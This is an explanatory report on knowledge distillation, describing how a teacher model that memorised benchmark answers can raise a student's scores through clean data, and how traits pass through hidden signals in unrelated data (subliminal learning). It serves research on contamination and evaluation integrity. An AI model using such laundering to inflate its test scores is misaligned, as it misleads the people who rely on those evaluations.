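# Distillation from overfit teacher models: how memorisation passes to students trained on clean data

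## Distillation, memorisation and contaminated teachers

Knowledge distillation trains one machine learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers mostly use it to make a small model that is cheap to run behave like a large one. The student can also learn things from the teacher that nobody intended to pass on, including the answers to a test.

Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024), in *Data Laundering*, showed that a student can gain from a teacher's memorisation of a test without ever training on the test's questions. They trained a teacher on the questions and answers of GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. They then trained a two-layer language model, the student, on the teacher's outputs for a different set of questions, taken from medical exams. The student scored 73.94% on GPQA, while a model of the same design with no teacher scored 25.76%,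 about what guessing among four options would give. They call raising a score in this way "data laundering".

### How a student learns from a teacher

A model that chooses among fixed answers first computes a raw score for each one, called a logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. If z_i is the logit of answer i, its probability is

q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

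where T is the temperature, normally 1. Suppose a teacher's logits for three possible answers are 4, 2 and 0.

| Answer | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.867 | 0.665 |
| B | 2 | 0.117 | 0.245 |
| C | 0 | 0.016 | 0.090 |

The higher temperature flattens the probabilities without changing their order. The soft label is the teacher's full set of probabilities, whereas an ordinary label would contain only the letter A.

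Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, argued that much of what a teacher has learned lies in the probabilities it gives to wrong answers. A model is unlikely to mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but far less likely to mistake it for a carrot. At a temperature of 1, a confident teacher gives wrong answers such tiny probabilities that they hardly affect the student's training, and raising the temperature increases their effect. Training moves each of the student's logits in proportion to the gap between the student's probability and the teacher's. In the example above, if the student starts with one third on each answer and trains at T = 2, the soft label lowers C's logit nearly three times as fast as B's, while the ordinary label would lower both equally.

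Soft labels can teach a student about things missing from its own data. Hinton and colleagues removed every handwritten 3 from a student's training images of digits. The student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after the researchers corrected its bias against answering "3", using test performance to choose the size of the correction. The teacher had trained on 3s, and its soft labels for the other digits reflected how much each one looked like a 3. This transfer was legitimate, but a memorised test answer would have to reach a student trained on clean data in the same indirect way, through the teacher's outputs on other inputs.

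Most students learn from the true labels and the teacher together. The standard loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

L_student = (1 − α) L_hard + α L_soft

L_hard measures the student's error against the true labels, and L_soft measures its distance from the teacher's outputs. The weight α runs from 0, which is ordinary training without a teacher, to 1, where the true labels are not used. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same loss for language models. There the "answers" are all the tokens (words or pieces of words) that could come next, and the true label is the token that does come next in the training text.

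L_soft is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p_i log(p_i / q_i), where p is the teacher's probability and q the student's. Researchers multiply it by T² because the gradients from soft labels shrink as 1/T². L_soft can also be the squared difference between the two models' logits. Hinton and colleagues showed that the two losses are equivalent at high temperatures if each model's logits average zero on every example.

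All of this is logit distillation, which requires the teacher's logits or probabilities, whereas sequence distillation needs only its text. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016) introduced sequence distillation for machine translation: train a teacher, have it translate the training sentences, then train the student on those translations as if they were ordinary data. A developer can do this with a teacher available only through a chat window.

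Both methods have a weakness when the training text comes from the teacher or a fixed dataset. Once deployed, the student has to continue from its own text, including its mistakes, and a perfect worked solution gives it little help after it has gone wrong at the second step. In on-policy distillation, the student therefore writes the text and the teacher grades each token. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) points out that this changes the source of the text but need not change the form of the teaching. The grades can still be soft labels, so one training run can be both on-policy and logit distillation.

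Distillation is now a routine part of building smaller models. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes six smaller models that Alibaba's Qwen team trained first on text from larger teachers and then on-policy, matching the teachers' logits. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other areas, which the developers merged into one model by on-policy distillation. Small models are appealing partly because, as Lu notes in *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), they can run locally and, with strong training, often beat larger general models in their own field. But a developer who uses another company's model as a teacher usually can't find out everything it was trained on.

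### Overfitting, memorisation and contamination

A model is overfit when it fits its training examples so closely that its performance on new ones suffers or lags behind. A model has memorised an example if it gets that example right only because the example was in its training data. A model can memorise many examples and still do well on new ones.

Some researchers use "memorisation" to mean only that a model has stored something. *Excess Separability* (2026), drawing on earlier work by Magar and Schwartz, notes that a model can store a test item without using it to answer. Traces of a test inside a model therefore don't prove that its score is inflated.

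Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. A contaminated teacher has trained on items from the test later used to evaluate its student. Many benchmarks come with official training questions, and a teacher that trained only on those is not contaminated in this sense. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) treats this as a milder problem, called task contamination. A model trained on 10,000 school maths problems may solve the next one by completing a familiar pattern, whereas it may have to reason through the problem if it has trained on only three.

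In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained some teachers on GPQA test items and others on the training questions of ARC-Challenge, a school science benchmark. Students improved on both benchmarks, but their gains on ARC-Challenge came from practice at the task, not leaked answers.

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) defines contamination more broadly than this report does. It includes cases where the training data contains the documents behind a question, the later outcome a model must predict, or many items built on the same pattern. Its "direct" type, where the training data contains a test item in any form, including a paraphrase or translation, is the closest to our definition.

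### What "clean" means

Claims about inherited scores rest on the student's data being clean, and researchers use the word for at least three conditions.

The weakest condition is that the data contain no test items. Developers usually check this by searching for matching strings of words, which catches verbatim copies but misses most rewordings. A stricter condition also rules out paraphrases and other items that pose the same problem in different words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an openly documented language model, for such "semantic duplicates" and found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. No single standard filter they tested removed more than 6.5% of the confirmed duplicates. Developers who say they removed the test set have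 therefore often removed little more than its exact wording. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) adds that fragments of solutions and text distilled from other models can also survive the removal.

The strictest condition is that the data contain no related content. The student in the medical-exam experiment does not meet it, because its training data and GPQA both consist of multiple-choice questions with scientific content. Some students in the 2026 experiments by Mansurov and colleagues come much closer, because they trained only on number sequences generated by the teacher.

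In ordinary training, content related to a benchmark may matter little if it contains no duplicates of the benchmark's items. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained a model on the texts most similar to MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning over short stories, the texts contained no duplicates and accuracy barely changed. Distillation is different because a related question can also prompt a contaminated teacher to produce output shaped by the answers it memorised.

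In sequence distillation, a contaminated teacher can reproduce test questions in the text it writes, and a student trained on that text then learns from the test questions directly. Contamination checks therefore need to cover the teacher's answers as well as the prompts.

### Isolating the inherited gain

A student may score well on a test because its teacher passed on what it learned from the test items, or because the teacher was good and distillation worked as intended. To tell these apart, an experimenter needs two teachers that differ only in whether they trained on the test items, and one student from each. The students must share their design, starting weights, training questions and settings. The experimenter also needs two baseline models of the student's size, trained without a teacher, only one of which has the test items in its training data.

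The following scores are invented.

| Model | Clean version | Contaminated version |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 50% | 95% |
| Student (own data clean in both cases) | 38% | 45% |
| Baseline | 34% | 64% |

The inherited gain is the score of the contaminated teacher's student minus that of the clean teacher's student, 45 − 38 = 7 percentage points. The direct contamination gain is the difference between the baselines, 64 − 34 = 30 points. The student has therefore inherited a little under a quarter of what a model of its size gains by training on the test itself. Without the clean teacher, comparing the student with the clean baseline would have given a gain of 11 points, including 4 that come from having any teacher, even a clean one.

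The opening GPQA result lacks this control, because its 25.76% baseline comes from a model with no teacher. A clean teacher seems unlikely to have raised a two-layer model far above guessing on such a hard test, so most of the 48-point rise probably comes from the teacher's contamination, but the experiment did not measure how much. *Training on the Test Model* (2024), a study of search ranking, compared distillation from a contaminated teacher with both ordinary distillation and ordinary training.

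The 2026 experiments by Mansurov and colleagues also included a clean teacher for one small student. After training on teacher-written answers to general questions, that student scored 26.26% on GPQA with the clean teacher, the same as before training, and 31.31% with the contaminated one. The inherited gain of 5.05 points amounts to ten more correct answers on the 198-question version of GPQA they used. Most of the paper's results come from a single training run, and a difference of that size could be chance.

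*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured the gain from training directly on benchmarks. A language model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) averaged 42.47% on six benchmarks after training on 15,000 clean examples, and 53.27% after training on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of all six benchmarks. Its score rose by about 18 points on one mathematics competition, AIME 2025, but did not rise on another, AMC 2023. Since training directly on a test does not always raise the score, a student's failure to improve on a benchmark is weak evidence that its teacher was clean.

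### Accuracy, recall and traces

Studies of what passes from teacher to student measure different outcomes. Some measure test accuracy, the share of questions the student gets right. Others measure whether the student can reproduce passages of training text word for word. A third group uses membership inference attacks, which guess from a model's behaviour whether a given example was in the training data.

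Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, gave models the first 50 tokens of a training passage and counted it as memorised only if the model produced the next 50 exactly. Their main student reproduced 0.07% of the passages, compared with 0.17% for a baseline of the same size, yet the student was slightly better at predicting new text. The teacher, student and baseline all trained on the same passages, so the experiment did not test distillation on clean data. The result is good news for privacy but is weak evidence about benchmark scores, because a student could pick the right option on a multiple-choice test without being able to recite a line of the question.

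Distillation can improve accuracy on some kinds of test but not others. In a study by He and colleagues, applying distillation late in a model's training improved its reasoning scores, but no setting made it recall facts better than a model that had continued with ordinary training.

Distillation temperature may have opposite effects on how much training text a student reproduces and how vulnerable it is to membership inference. Borkar and colleagues found that students reproduced less text as the temperature rose. They contrast this with an earlier study by Jagielski and colleagues, in which lower temperatures made students less vulnerable.

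## Theory: recovering memorised labels from a teacher's soft labels

A soft label describes the teacher's answer to one question, so it is not obvious how it could help a student answer another. If both answers follow the same rule, the student may have learned the rule. Behrens and Zdeborová (2026), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, ruled this out by training teachers on labels that followed no rule.

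A teacher trained on random inputs, each with a random label, until it had memorised the labels. A student then trained on a fraction ρ of these inputs, with the teacher's soft labels as its targets, and was tested on the remaining, held-out inputs. Because the labels are random, a held-out input contains no information about its own label, so a student can beat chance only if information about the label reached it through the teacher. Students beat chance, and in some settings they got every held-out label right.

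### A teacher with two weights

The simplest teacher is linear. It multiplies each number in the input by a weight and adds up the results to get a logit. With two possible labels, "yes" and "no", it needs only one logit, and it predicts "yes" when the logit is positive and "no" when it is negative.

Suppose we label four inputs, each a pair of numbers, by coin toss. A teacher trained on them learns the weights 3 and −2, which reproduce all four labels. The student trains only on two of the inputs, A and B.

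| Input | Numbers | Coin-toss label | Teacher's logit | Student's use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | yes | 3×2 − 2×1 = 4 | training |
| B | (1, 2) | no | 3×1 − 2×2 = −1 | training |
| C | (1, 1) | yes | 3×1 − 2×1 = 1 | held out |
| D | (3, 5) | no | 3×3 − 2×5 = −1 | held out |

The logits for A and B give the student two equations for the teacher's weights, w₁ and w₂:

2w₁ + w₂ = 4

w₁ + 2w₂ = −1

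Doubling the first equation and subtracting the second gives 3w₁ = 9, so w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −2. The student now has the teacher's exact weights, so it gives the same output as the teacher for every input, including C and D.

The labels of A and B alone would not have determined those of C and D, because they show only that 2w₁ + w₂ is positive and w₁ + 2w₂ is negative. The weights (2, −3) and (7, −4) both meet these conditions, but the first get C wrong and the second get D wrong.

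A soft label works as well as a logit here because the logit can be computed from it. The teacher's probability of "yes" is q = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T)), where z is the logit and T is the temperature, so z = T log(q / (1 − q)). If the temperature is unknown, the student can still find the weights up to a common positive factor, which doesn't change any of the answers.

A and B need not come from the teacher's training data. Suppose the student trains on the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) instead. The teacher's logits for them are 3 and −2, its two weights. The student then gets all four coin-toss labels right, even though it trained on none of the four inputs. This is a small example of data laundering, because a contaminated teacher has passed on memorised labels through clean data.

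The student's inputs need to vary in enough directions. The inputs (1, 0) and (2, 0) produce the logits 3 and 6, which both show only that w₁ = 3. A student that started with both weights at zero would end with the weights (3, 0). It would output "yes" for all four questions and get two right.

Phuong and Lampert (2019), in *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation*, proved the general version. Their teacher and student are both linear with d weights, and the student starts from zero and trains on soft labels by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the loss. The training inputs are independent draws from any distribution that has a density, meaning roughly that it spreads over the whole space of inputs. If the student sees at least d inputs, its weights converge exactly to the teacher's weights, w*. If it sees fewer, they converge to

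ŵ = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀw*

where the columns of the matrix X are the training inputs. This is the projection of w* onto the span of the data: of all the weights that can be built by adding up multiples of the training inputs, it is the set closest to w*. The student can get no closer because every step of gradient descent adds a multiple of its training inputs to its weights. The theorem holds for any linear teacher, whether it has learned a rule or memorised coin tosses.

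Real students rarely start from zero weights, and *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) gives the result for a linear student with other starting weights, w₀. Training closes only the part of the gap w* − w₀ that lies in the span of the data, so nothing passes to the student if the gap is at right angles to the data. Clean data can therefore pass memorised test answers to a linear student, provided the clean inputs and the test items depend on the same weights.

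### From two weights to 1,600

Behrens and Zdeborová used linear teachers with d = 1,600 weights. If such a teacher memorises n = 2,400 examples and the student is trained on its soft labels for a fraction ρ = 0.8 of them, the student has 1,920 equations for 1,600 unknowns. It can solve for the teacher's weights and use them to recover the labels of all 480 held-out examples.

If the teacher memorises only 1,600 examples, the student gets 1,280 equations, which infinitely many sets of weights satisfy. The researchers use the pseudo-inverse, which picks the smallest such set, and this is also Phuong and Lampert's projection. The student now gets more of the 320 held-out labels right than it would by chance, but not all of them. It does better than chance because every example the teacher memorises shifts the same 1,600 weights, which determine every logit. The logits for the 1,280 examples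 the student sees therefore depend a little on the labels of the 320 it doesn't.

Two thresholds separate these outcomes. The student can identify the teacher once ρn reaches d, or n/d reaches 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.8, this happens at n/d = 1.25, or 2,000 examples. In Behrens and Zdeborová's measurements, held-out accuracy reached 99% at an n/d of about 1.26.

The other threshold is the teacher's capacity. A theorem that Thomas Cover proved in 1965 implies that a large linear model can memorise random two-way labels for up to about 2d examples, and the researchers measured a limit of about 1.96d. The small example, with four inputs and a teacher with two weights, is exactly at the 2d limit, and the teacher can reproduce eight of the 16 possible labellings.

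| Teacher's examples (n) | n/d | Student's equations | Held-out examples | Outcome for d = 1,600 and ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 1.0 | 1,280 | 320 | Student recovers some held-out labels |
| 2,400 | 1.5 | 1,920 | 480 | Student recovers the teacher and every held-out label |
| 4,000 | 2.5 | 3,200 | 800 | Student recovers the teacher, but the teacher has not memorised all the labels |

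Full recovery requires n/d to lie between 1/ρ and 2, so a student trained only on the teacher's examples needs at least half of them. This limit doesn't apply if the student can also train on other inputs, because Phuong and Lampert's theorem requires only d independent inputs, whether or not the teacher was trained on them.

A student trained only on true labels predicts the remaining labels at chance, however many it sees. The labels are independent coin tosses, so 1,920 of them carry no information about the other 480. Knowing that some linear teacher fits all 2,400 doesn't help either, because well below the capacity limit such a teacher exists for almost every possible set of labels.

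### Temperature, classes and missing probabilities

In exact arithmetic, the student could recover a logit from a soft label at any temperature. In practice, it learns by gradient descent, and the temperature determines how much of the teacher's information is large enough to affect training. The table shows the teacher's probability of "yes" for inputs A and B in the small example.

| Temperature | A (logit 4) | B (logit −1) |
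|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.00005 |
| 1 | 0.982 | 0.269 |
| 20 | 0.550 | 0.488 |
| 1,000 | 0.501 | 0.500 |

At very low temperatures the soft labels are nearly identical to the true labels, which carry no information about the held-out examples. At very high temperatures every soft label is nearly uniform, with almost no difference even between "yes" and "no". Held-out labels leak at temperatures between these extremes, and many of the experiments used 10 or 20. In Borkar and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, higher temperatures reduced word-for-word recall.

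The student needs about d examples, whatever the number of classes. With c classes, the teacher has c sets of d weights, but adding the same amount to every class's logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the student has (c − 1)d unknowns to find. Each soft label supplies c − 1 independent numbers, because the last probability follows from the others. With 10 classes and d = 1,000, the student has 9,000 unknowns, and 1,000 examples provide 9,000 equations.

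Behrens and Zdeborová found, meanwhile, that the number of examples a teacher could memorise grew roughly in proportion to c / log c in experiments with 2 to 50 classes, where c is the number of classes. A teacher with many classes can memorise far more examples than a student needs to identify the teacher, so the student might recover all of them after seeing a small fraction. Students again reached up to 100% accuracy on held-out examples. A full soft label from a language model contains a number for each of tens of thousands of tokens, but nobody has derived comparable thresholds for such models.

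Developers seldom keep every probability in a soft label, because storing one for each token in the vocabulary at every position takes too much space. They often save only the largest few. To test how this affects leakage, the researchers took networks with 100 classes and set the smallest 1, 10 or 50 entries of every soft label to zero. Where the student would otherwise have matched the teacher, zeroing even the smallest entry of each label greatly reduced the student's held-out accuracy.

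This suggests that saving only the top probabilities may block much of the leak, as the researchers suspect. However, the test was harsh because even the smallest probabilities are far from negligible at a temperature of 20, so replacing one with zero gives the student a false value instead of just withholding the true one. The altered soft labels also no longer added up to 1. A developer who rescales the remaining probabilities, or leaves the missing ones out of the loss, might see a different result.

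Another experiment traced the leak to a class's entries in the soft labels of other classes' examples. The researchers removed every example of one class from the student's training data but left that class's entries in the remaining soft labels. The student still did well on held-out examples of the missing class. When they instead kept the examples and deleted the class's entries from the soft labels of all the other classes, accuracy on that class fell sharply, while accuracy on the other classes barely fell. Hinton and colleagues' student must have learned to recognise 3s from the same kind of entry, but here the classes were random and had nothing in common.

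### Networks with a hidden layer

Linear models are a special case because solving linear equations can recover the teacher's weights. The researchers also used networks with a hidden layer of intermediate units, called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the inputs and replaces a negative result with zero, and the network computes its logits from the neurons' outputs. No simple formula recovers such a teacher's weights from its logits, so the student must be trained by gradient descent.

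Memorised labels still leaked to students in one small demonstration. A teacher with 300 hidden neurons memorised random labels from 20 classes for points on a plane, and the students trained on 60% of the points. Students given only the true labels got about 6% of the remaining points right, close to the 5% expected from guessing, while students given the teacher's soft labels got about 66% right.

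Larger experiments used 100 classes, inputs of 1,000 numbers each, and 500 hidden neurons in both teacher and student. The students reached two kinds of solution. Some memorised the soft labels of their own training examples, which was enough to score above chance on the held-out ones. Others learned to give the same answers as the teacher on all inputs, and so got 100% of the held-out examples right. The linear experiments had not shown this split.

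The amount of training data influenced which solution a student reached. With relatively few examples, a student could memorise all the soft labels it received. With more, it lacked the capacity to memorise them all and misclassified some of its training examples, even though the teacher classified them all correctly. Held-out accuracy also fell, then rose again once there was enough data for the student to match the teacher.

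In one setting, the teacher had memorised 100,000 examples and the student trained on 65,000 of them. The student's accuracy on training and held-out examples first levelled off at different values, both above chance, and then jumped to 100% on both.

To find out what the student had learned before the jump, the researchers trained a second group of students on shuffled soft labels. Each example received the soft label of another example in the same class, so the correct class still had the highest probability, but the other probabilities were no longer related to the input. Just before the jump, the ordinary student's accuracy on its training examples was close to that of the students with shuffled labels. The ordinary student seems to have first memorised what it could and learned the teacher's function only later.

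The jump makes inherited gains harder to measure. A student that has gained little from a contaminated teacher might gain much more with further training or more data, and this would be hard to predict from its earlier progress.

The student did not have to be the same size as the teacher. The researchers kept the teacher at 500 hidden neurons and varied the student between 100 and 2,000. Among students that had not matched the teacher's function, some of those smaller than the teacher did best on held-out examples. But the relationship was irregular. With ρ = 0.3, students with 250 and 1,000 neurons did about equally well. Using a small student therefore does not necessarily prevent the teacher's memorisation from passing to it.

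### Inheriting a failure to generalise

Random labels contain no general rule to learn, whereas most real teachers have learned some general rules and memorised some particular answers. Behrens and Zdeborová used modular addition to study a teacher that could have learned a rule but had not yet done so. The task is to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. The teacher trained on 3,830 of the 12,769 possible pairs.

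The teacher was a one-layer transformer, a small version of the type of network used for language models. On this task, such a network first memorises its training pairs but fails on new ones. Much later, and rather suddenly, it learns to add and gets new pairs right too, which researchers call grokking. Behrens and Zdeborová saved the teacher at three points in its training. It solved almost no new pairs at the first point, did only slightly better at the second, and did well at the third.

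When the teacher had mostly memorised, students trained at high temperatures did better on pairs the teacher had memorised than on pairs neither model had trained on. The soft labels passed on the memorised answers but not the rule behind them. They also kept the students from learning the rule themselves, so the students failed to generalise, as the teacher had. Networks with two hidden layers of 200 neurons behaved the same way as the transformers.

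At low temperatures, stopping the teacher's training earlier or later made no difference. The teacher's soft labels were then almost identical to the true labels whether or not it had learned to add, and a student that saw enough pairs could grok on its own.

High temperatures helped the student when the teacher had learned to add. At a temperature of 10, a student that saw 30% of the teacher's pairs, about 1,150 of all 12,769, solved new pairs after a few passes through its data. The temperature that best passes on memorised answers can therefore also teach the rule fastest, if the teacher has learned it. When a student improves quickly on a public test, a developer can't tell from the speed alone whether it is learning the rule or picking up memorised answers.

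An overfit teacher could therefore inflate a student's score on benchmark items the teacher had memorised and lower its score on new items. Comparing the student with a baseline on the old test alone would show only the improvement.

### Random sequences in GPT-2

The experiment closest to a modern language model used GPT-2. The researchers changed the model's output from a choice of next token to a choice among 1,000 classes. They generated 6,000 sequences of three random numbers between 1 and 1,000, gave each sequence a random class and trained the teacher to memorise which class went with each sequence. The students, also GPT-2 models, trained on part of the data with the teacher's soft labels at a temperature of 20.

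| Share of sequences the student saw | Sequences seen | Held-out sequences | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,200 | 4,800 | 21% |
| 50% | 3,000 | 3,000 | 52% |
| 80% | 4,800 | 1,200 | 65% |

Guessing would give about 0.1% accuracy. The student trained on 20% of the sequences got roughly 1,000 unseen ones right, nearly as many as were in its training set.

The sequences shared numbers, which may have helped the student. Each number appears about 18 times across the 6,000 sequences, so a student will usually have seen the numbers in a held-out sequence in other combinations. These overlaps would not help a student that saw only true labels, because the classes are random, but with soft labels they could help it work out how the teacher responds to each number. Questions in a real benchmark also share words and subjects with questions outside it, though far less regularly.

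No GPT-2 student recovered all the held-out labels. Students with a single hidden layer had matched the teacher's function exactly, but the researchers found no settings in which a GPT-2 student did so.

### From random labels to contaminated benchmarks

All these students trained on inputs that their teacher had memorised, whereas a student trained on clean data by a contaminated teacher sees different inputs. Linear models can still leak memorised labels in this case, and the different inputs can even make the leak easier. Suppose the two-weight teacher gives only "yes" or "no" answers. On its own training inputs, these answers match the coin tosses, so the student learns no more from them than from the true labels. On new inputs, the teacher's answers depend on its weights. It answers "yes" to (3, 4), where its logit is 9 − 8 = 1, and "no" to (5, 8), where its logit is 15 − 16 = −1. Every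 set of weights consistent with those two answers also gives the right labels for A, B, C and D, so the student can recover all four coin tosses from two clean inputs without any soft labels.

In sequence distillation, a teacher's answers to questions outside its training set can carry information about what it has memorised. The random-label experiments don't rule this out. They found that little leaks when soft labels are close to true labels, but that result depends on the student training on the teacher's own examples, for which the teacher's best answer is the true label. Experiments are needed to test whether a language model's answers carry enough information to matter.

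In the linear theory, nothing passes to the student when its data miss the relevant directions. This condition is hard to apply to a language model. A teacher plausibly uses some of the same weights for medical exam questions and for GPQA, but nobody can tell this from the questions alone. Phuong and Lampert also derive a bound on how often a student with too little data will disagree with its teacher. The bound applies to new inputs from the same distribution as the student's training data, so it guarantees nothing about a benchmark that looks different from that data.

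The inputs in these experiments were also not much like real questions. *Knowledge Distillation for Random Data*, an earlier workshop paper by Behrens, partly answers this objection by reporting that held-out information also leaked with randomised real-world data. Information also leaked when students learned from similarities between the teacher's internal representations of inputs instead of from its logits. But randomising the data removes the ordinary relationship between questions and answers. A teacher contaminated with a real benchmark has usually learned the subject as well as the answers, and Behrens and Zdeborová did not test a teacher that combined random-label memorisation with general learning. A student with limited capacity might learn the general knowledge first and little of what the teacher memorised.

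The GPT-2 results are also harder to interpret because the teacher and student had the same architecture and both started from a pretrained GPT-2. A shared starting point can itself make it easier for information to pass between two models.

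## Theory: transfer through unrelated data when teacher and student start from the same weights

A teacher model can pass on a trait, such as a preference for owls, to a student through data with no visible connection to that trait. Cloud and colleagues described this effect in July 2025 as subliminal learning, and published it in *Nature* in 2026 as *Language Models Transmit Behavioural Traits Through Hidden Signals in Data*. Subliminal learning is closer than the random-label experiments to distilling a contaminated teacher on clean data, because the student never trains on the inputs that gave the teacher its trait. But the theory behind it assumes that teacher and student start from the same weights.

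### A preference passed on through numbers

In the main experiment, the researchers take two copies of a language model. They tell one copy, the teacher, in its system prompt (a standing instruction) that it loves owls, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers, then fine-tune the other copy, the student, on the remaining lists, without the system prompt. Finally, they ask the student about its favourite animal.

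Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated this with Alibaba's openly available Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using 10,000 answers from each teacher. When training and testing both used Qwen's default system prompt, students of a teacher that preferred wolves mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of their answers, against a baseline of 8.9%. When the system prompt instead named the model as ChatGPT, the figure reached 97.9%. A preference for dolphins did not transfer.

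Cloud and colleagues found that the preference usually did not pass between different models. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a GPT-4.1 teacher and a Qwen student. Mansurov and colleagues later adapted the number-sequence design to GPQA.

### Digits learned from noise

Cloud and colleagues also designed a smaller experiment that is easier to analyse, which Chauhan and Shah (2026) reran in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*. A network takes an image and outputs 13 logits, ten for the digits 0 to 9 and three auxiliary logits with no assigned meaning. The teacher trains on labelled handwritten digits, using only the ten digit logits. The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher, but it trains on images of pure noise to match only the teacher's three auxiliary logits.

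The teacher then classified 94.3% of new digits correctly and the student 54.3%, compared with 10% for guessing. The student's training data included no digits, labels or digit logits from the teacher.

This is possible because all 13 logits depend on the same hidden layers. Learning digits changed the teacher's hidden layers, which also changed its auxiliary logits. To match them, the student had to change its own hidden layers in a similar way, which made its untrained digit logits useful. In another set of runs, the student averaged 42.3% accuracy. Freezing its first layer cut this to 15.2%, while freezing its last layer cut it only to 38.2%.

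### Why one small step helps the student

Cloud and colleagues proved that a small enough training step on the teacher's outputs cannot move the student away from the teacher, whatever inputs the student trains on. The argument takes a few lines for squared loss, and *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses its main steps to analyse the digit experiment.

Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights, and suppose the teacher's training moved them by Δ. Let f(θ) be the list of outputs that a model with weights θ gives on the student's training inputs. The student tries to reduce

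½‖f(θ) − f(θ₀ + Δ)‖²

where ‖ ‖² means the sum of the squares of the numbers inside.

The argument uses a table of sensitivities, J, known as the Jacobian. It has a row for every output on the student's inputs and a column for every weight, and each entry is the rate at which that output changes as that weight changes. If Δ is small, JΔ is the change that the teacher's training made to its outputs on the student's inputs:

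f(θ₀ + Δ) ≈ f(θ₀) + JΔ

The student starts at θ₀, so JΔ is also the gap it has to close. Gradient descent changes each weight according to its influence on that gap. In symbols, it multiplies the gap by Jᵀ, which is J with rows and columns swapped. With a step size of η, the student's weights change by

s = ηJᵀJΔ

The inner product of s and Δ, found by multiplying matching entries and adding up the results, is positive if the two changes point less than 90 degrees apart. Here it is

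Δ·s = ηΔᵀJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖²

A sum of squares is never negative, so the student moves towards the teacher, or stays where it is if the teacher's training did not change its outputs on these inputs.

Now suppose that Δ came from a single gradient step on memorised test items. Let L_mem be the loss on those items, ∇L_mem its gradient at θ₀ and ε the teacher's step size, so that Δ = −ε∇L_mem. To first order, which means ignoring terms that become negligible for small steps, the student's step changes its own loss on the test items by

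∇L_mem·s = −(1/ε)Δ·s = −(η/ε)‖JΔ‖²

This is negative unless JΔ is zero. The student gets better at the test items without training on them.

A linear model with two weights shows both the result and how it can fail. The test item is the input (2, −1), with correct logit 5. The teacher starts with both weights at zero, and one step with ε = 0.2 moves them to (2, −1), which gives a logit of 5. The student then takes one step with η = 0.1 on a single clean input.

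| Student's starting weights | Clean input | Teacher's logit | Student's step | Student's logit on the test item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 | (0.1, 0.1) | rises from 0 to 0.1 |
| (0, 0) | (1, 2) | 0 | (0, 0) | stays at 0 |
| (0, 3) | (1, 1) | 1 | (−0.2, −0.2) | falls from −3 to −3.2 |

With the clean input (1, 1) and a shared start, the student's second weight moves the wrong way, but its answer to the test item still improves. The input (1, 2) has no effect because the teacher's logit for it is zero both before and after training. The student that starts at (0, 3) gets worse. Its gap to the teacher on (1, 1) comes mostly from the different starting point, so closing that gap does not reproduce what the teacher learned.

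### Beyond one small step

The theorem gives the direction of the student's first step but not the size of the effect. If the student in the example kept training on (1, 1), it would end with weights (0.5, 0.5) and a logit of 0.5 on the test item, a tenth of the teacher's. The choice of clean data matters because J depends on it. Li and colleagues report that random noise passes on more than structured images do in the digit experiment.

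The theorem also does not cover training over many steps, because J changes as the weights change. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tracked each step of the digit experiment from 100 random starts. The direction that matched the teacher's auxiliary logits also improved digit classification on about 78% of steps. It was almost at right angles to the direction for improving digit classification, with an average cosine of 0.0075, where 1 would mean identical directions. Removing the overlapping part of each step reduced students' average digit accuracy from 55.3% to 10.1%, which is about chance, but they matched the auxiliary logits just as well.

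A teacher that has moved far from the shared starting weights may pass nothing on to the student. Chauhan and Shah varied the teacher's learning rate, which sets the size of its training steps.

| Teacher's learning rate | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 91.9% | 56.8% |
| 0.001 | 96.2% | 49.9% |
| 0.003 | 96.6% | 27.5% |
| 0.01 | 94.8% | 10.4% |

The teacher with the highest rate here could still recognise the digits, and its auxiliary logits contained about as much information about them as before, but its student could no longer use that information. A teacher trained on a test until it has memorised every answer might also move too far from its starting weights for the theorem to apply.

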